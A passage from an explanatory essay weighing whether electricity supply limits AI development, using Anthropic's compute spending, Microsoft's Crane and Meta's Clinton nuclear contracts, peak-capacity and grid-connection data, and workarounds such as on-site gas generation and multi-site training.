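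Developers also have to run their finished models for customers. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If Anthropic divides its research computing as the other three developers do, its final training runs account for well under a quarter of this spending.

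Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's total data center capacity at 1.4 GW in 2025, 5 GW in 2026, 9.5 GW in 2027 and more than 15 GW in 2028. The later figures are plans, and some of the sites may open late. But the company's spending has already risen. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that it spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

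A 1e26 FLOP training run on H100s uses about a seventeenth of the Crane reactor's output for 100 days. The New Carlisle campus uses the output of one and a half Cranes. Anthropic uses about six Cranes' worth in 2026 and would use about 18 in 2028, or roughly two-thirds of the output of Constellation's nuclear fleet. Anthropic is also only one customer among many. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025.

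A shortage of electricity would probably hurt a company like Anthropic well before it prevented any single training run. With a gigawatt less than it wanted, the company could still train its next model by taking chips away from experiments or customers, but it would have fewer experiments to learn from or less revenue to pay for the model after that.

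## Do the deals show that electricity is the limit?

The deals alone don't show that electricity is the limit. A shortage of reliable power would explain why Microsoft and Meta signed, but so would their clean-energy goals, and neither contract gets a data center connected to the grid any sooner. Other evidence of a shortage is stronger, but most of it concerns two narrower problems: meeting demand in the few hours a year when it peaks, and connecting new sites to the grid.

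### The case for a shortage

Microsoft agreed to buy a closed reactor's output for 20 years, reportedly at close to $100 per megawatt-hour, and to wait up to four years for the first delivery. It would have had little reason to accept those terms if it could have bought cheap, reliable power sooner. Firm power, which a buyer can count on at almost any hour, must therefore have been hard to find.

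The CSIS researchers who call electricity the tightest constraint on US computing explain how firm power could run short even as the country builds more power plants. US generating capacity grew by 172 GW between 2010 and 2025, to 1,318 GW. But grid planners count only the share of a plant's capacity they expect to have when demand peaks. PJM counts 95 percent for nuclear, 84 percent for coal, 78 percent for gas, 34 percent for onshore wind and 13 percent for solar. At those rates, Crane's 835 MW counts as about 790 MW, and a solar developer would have to build about 6,100 MW to match it. When the researchers applied PJM's percentages to the whole country, they found that capacity available at peak demand had not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk.

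They also argue that data center developers now care more about getting power quickly than about its price. Their example is xAI, which rented truck-mounted gas generators for its Memphis site because a grid connection would have taken too long, even though the generators cost much more per unit of electricity than a large power plant.

The best-known evidence for the argument came from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2025. He told the BG2 podcast that the company's biggest problem was power and that it could end up with "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". He said this was already happening: "I don't have warm shells to plug into." Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity* quotes the remark at length.

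Techzine's *Satya Nadella* explains that a shell is an empty data center building with its power and other infrastructure ready. Nadella was describing a shortage of finished buildings near power, which could result from slow construction as well as a lack of electricity. He was also answering a question about whether the industry might soon have too much computing capacity, and a chief executive who is spending heavily on chips has an obvious reason to say that the problem is something other than too many chips. Still, he was admitting that expensive equipment was sitting unused, which would be embarrassing to make up. Crane could not have powered those chips at the time because it was at least a year from running.

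### Other reasons to sign the same contracts

Clean-energy pledges could explain both deals even without a shortage of electricity. Microsoft and Google have both promised to become carbon neutral or better by 2030, and technology companies signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. In November 2025, Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, said that fossil fuels do not meet some buyers' long-term sustainability goals, Utility Dive reported. He also said that a nuclear plant can offer a fixed price, while nobody can predict gas prices over 20 years. Walmart, a retailer, agreed in June 2026 to buy 176 MW from Constellation's Dresden plant, mainly for a distribution center, according to Nuclear News.

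One reply is that a company that only needed to meet a pledge could have bought credits from wind and solar farms instead of power from a reactor. Microsoft agreed to pay more than the market price, so it presumably valued power that is available around the clock. But a company that wants clean power at every hour would pay extra for a reactor even if gas-fired power were plentiful, so the price alone doesn't show whether Microsoft paid more because electricity was scarce or because it wanted clean power.

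The Clinton deal is weaker evidence than the Crane deal because Clinton was already running. The contract is at least consistent with a shortage, since buyers in a shortage would rush to lock up existing supply. Dominguez has also argued that renewing a reactor's license should count as adding supply. But the contract would not help a Meta data center that was short of electricity.

A PPA also doesn't move a data center up the queue for a grid connection. The best counterargument is the CSIS researchers' claim that every new gigawatt of data center demand needs a matching gigawatt of peak capacity in the same planning region. If that is right, restarting Crane makes it easier for PJM to accept new data centers. But Microsoft would share that benefit with every other company building in PJM, including its competitors, so it is probably not the main reason Microsoft signed a 20-year contract.

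### Four ways to run short

People who say that electricity limits AI may mean that the country cannot generate enough electricity over a year, meet peak demand, or connect new sites fast enough, or that power costs too much. Crane helps with some of these problems much more than others.

Yearly energy supply is the least pressing constraint. US data centers used 176 million megawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the national total. The country's coal plants ran at 42 percent of their capacity that year, down from 61 percent in 2014. Running today's coal fleet at the 2014 rate would be dirty and hard on old equipment, but it would produce roughly another 310 million megawatt-hours a year, about 45 times Crane's output.

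Grid operators have to build for peak demand in the hottest and coldest hours of the year, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42 percent of capacity went unused for half of 2024, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). But PJM failed to buy as much future capacity as it thought it needed in 2025, and the main Texas grid operator, ERCOT, forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028. On an earnings call in August 2026, Dominguez said, "We have a peak capacity concern, not an energy concern." He said the system has significant capacity to spare in more than 99 percent of hours, as Utility Dive reported. Crane helps meet peak demand.

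The median new power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. Data centers have their own queue. By August 2026, developers in Texas had asked to connect about 474 GW of large loads, mostly data centers, more than five times ERCOT's record demand. Nobody expects most of them to be built. Developers often apply in several places for one project, and the speculative requests slow down the serious ones. Adding another reactor does not shorten this queue, and Crane itself nearly had to wait for transmission upgrades.

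Power would have to become extremely expensive before it stopped a company from training. At 1.7 kilowatts of facility power, running an H100 for a year at $100 per megawatt-hour costs about $1,500. The chip itself costs around $30,000. If it loses its value evenly over five years, leaving it idle wastes $6,000 a year, four times what the electricity would cost. A company with chips idle for lack of power would readily pay double Crane's reported price.

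Dominguez had already questioned the scale of the problem in May 2025, on Constellation Energy's (2025) first-quarter earnings call. He said demand was strong but that "the load is being overstated", and compared developers to fishermen who put several lines in the water. The company calculated that even if Nvidia doubled its output and sent every chip to Texas, the chips would use less power than some of the state's forecasts predicted. He also cited a Rocky Mountain Institute study that found utilities had overestimated long-term demand by an average of 23 percent over the previous decade.

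He has a commercial interest in this view. Constellation owns about 55 GW of existing plants, and high forecasts help regulated utilities win permission to build competing ones. If the peak is the only problem, customers can buy Constellation's existing power and cover the worst hours some other way. By November 2026 the company was pursuing contracts that add batteries, generation and reduced demand to its existing fleet (Martucci, *Constellation pursues hybrid capacity contracts alongside nuclear uprates*, 2026). But fear of a shortage also raises the value of existing plants, and Dominguez played down that fear while negotiating new sales (RTO Insider, *As it Pursues Deals, Constellation Says Data Center Load Growth Overstated*, 2025). The company announced the Clinton contract four weeks later. Whatever his motives, his point about duplicate requests seems right, since Works in Progress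 gives the same explanation for the long queues.

### Ways around the limit

If power costs much less than chips, a shortage should delay AI companies more than it stops them, because they can pay for new supply. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that supplying the power would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips by 2030. For each $30,000 H100, it allowed about $4,000 to build gas-fired capacity with carbon capture and $2,000 to run it, or 20 percent of the chip's price. It then doubled that share because a dollar's worth of chips in 2030 would draw twice as much power, since chips were getting cheaper faster than they were getting more efficient.

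Gas plants have become much more expensive since then. Epoch AI assumed $900 per kilowatt without carbon capture and $2,500 with it. By May 2025 Dominguez was quoting more than $2,000 for an ordinary new plant, and up to nearly $3,000. Putting those prices into Epoch AI's calculation, and leaving everything else alone, gives 36 to 47 percent. The conclusion survives, but mostly because the researchers had budgeted for carbon capture that few developers are likely to build. (Dominguez's plants compete with new gas plants, so he has reason to quote high prices.)

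Developers can avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. When xAI opened its Memphis site in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Works in Progress reports that 62 percent of data centers are considering some kind of off-grid supply, and *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink* (Saxena, 2026) describes operators turning to off-grid power because of connection delays. The largest projects are still at the planning stage. One in Homer City, Pennsylvania, would burn gas on the site of a demolished coal plant to run up to 4.4 GW of computing, according to The Information.

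The obstacles are mostly physical and political. In early 2025, large gas turbines were already backlogged to about 2030, and the IEA found that supplies of turbines and transformers tightened further over the following year. Transformers now take four or five years to arrive, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom, according to *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI). Gas plants also need pipelines, and the 303-mile Mountain Valley Pipeline through Appalachia took a decade. Axios describes local fights over data centers, electricity prices and pollution, and Ostrovsky notes that nitrogen dioxide levels spiked near xAI's Memphis turbines. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists political opposition, grid capacity and permitting among the tightening constraints in the United States.

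A data center that cuts its use when demand peaks needs no new peak capacity. Researchers at Duke University calculated that the existing grid could supply 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut their yearly consumption by 0.25 percent, equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. Dominguez said on the May 2025 call that this result required cuts "25% of the time", a hundred times the study's figure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* uses the study to argue that the country may need much less construction than people assume.

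Losing 22 hours of computing a year would matter little, and a site with backup generators might not lose even that. But as Ostrovsky notes, data centers would already be cutting back if it were easy. Training needs a high, steady supply of power, and Dominguez said in November 2025 that he did not expect data centers ever to switch their full load on and off. Constellation instead planned to pay other customers to cut back, and hoped to secure about 1,000 MW of reductions before the next few capacity auctions. That would free more capacity at the peak than Crane will add, without a new power plant. Even if the grid as a whole has spare capacity, though, a particular site might not get a connection.

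A developer who cannot find 10 GW in one place could look for smaller amounts at several sites. Each site would process part of a batch of training data, and the sites would then exchange results to update the model. Epoch AI considered an 11,000 km loop of fiber connecting data centers across the United States. Each exchange would take about 110 milliseconds, which allows about 240 million updates in a 300-day run. Epoch AI concluded that neither this delay nor the fiber's capacity was likely to limit training before power did.

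In October 2025 Epoch AI described a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would need about 830 MW, almost exactly Crane's output. Epoch thought developers would probably build multi-gigawatt sites before they tried this, though Microsoft has begun to link large sites. In *Satya Nadella*, Dwarkesh Patel describes Microsoft's connected Fairwater data centers, which should have more than 2 GW in total. Splitting up a run gets around a local power shortage but not a national one, because the run still needs as much power in total.

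### What would tell a shortage from a preference for clean power

Microsoft's reported price of $100 per megawatt-hour could reflect either a shortage of power or demand for clean power, and Meta's price is secret. Prices for reliable power that doesn't have to be clean are more useful evidence, because clean-energy pledges can't explain them. PJM's capacity auction pays plants to be available at peak demand, whatever their fuel, and its cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in 2025. In 2026 Constellation sold a 606 MW gas plant in Texas for about $1,420 per kilowatt, well above the $900 that Epoch AI had assumed two years earlier for a new one.

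The auction does exaggerate PJM's shortage of power plants. Works in Progress estimates that the auction's cost would have been 63 percent lower if 30 percent of the renewable projects stuck in PJM's queue for five years or more had been connected, and some industry observers blame PJM's forecasts. In Texas, wholesale electricity prices were low in August 2026 because batteries and other new supply had arrived before the data centers they were meant to serve.

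Crane's 2027 restart is earlier than the 2030 date for a newly ordered gas turbine, so it would suit a buyer who needs power soon. Constellation's other contracts look less urgent. Clinton's begins when the plant's state subsidy ends. The roughly 920 MW of nuclear contracts that Constellation signed in the second quarter of 2026 begin between 2029 and 2032, although nearly all of that power comes from reactors already running. The output may be committed to other customers until then, or the buyers' sites may not be ready. Either way, these buyers are planning for the next decade and will need other power for the next few years.

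Nadella's remark is still the main evidence that chips are sitting idle for lack of power. The World Economic Forum's *AI needs a smarter energy grid* (March 2026) cited it as proof that power had become the defining constraint on AI, but the repetition isn't new evidence. A count of unpowered chips, from Microsoft or anyone else, would be far more informative. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America* says Microsoft has an $80 billion backlog of cloud orders that it can't fill because of power constraints, but Stonepeak invests in infrastructure and is arguing for more of it. The IEA also found that advanced chips had become harder to get over the past year, so power was not the only thing in short supply.

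NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of US data center capacity planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, and it blames a shortage of power equipment such as transformers. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, gave a similar figure in July. Stonepeak puts the planned total at 16 GW and says only about 5 GW of it was under construction. These figures show that construction is behind schedule, but they don't separate projects that lack electricity from those that lack money, permits or a customer.

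The pauses in new connections also have different causes. AEP Ohio, a utility, stopped connecting data centers because its grid could not carry the load, according to NYU DRI. Texas paused its connection process in 2026 after Governor Greg Abbott asked developers to disclose their power supplies, their water use and any public money they were receiving. Constellation had several projects caught in the Texas pause but expected no meaningful delay.
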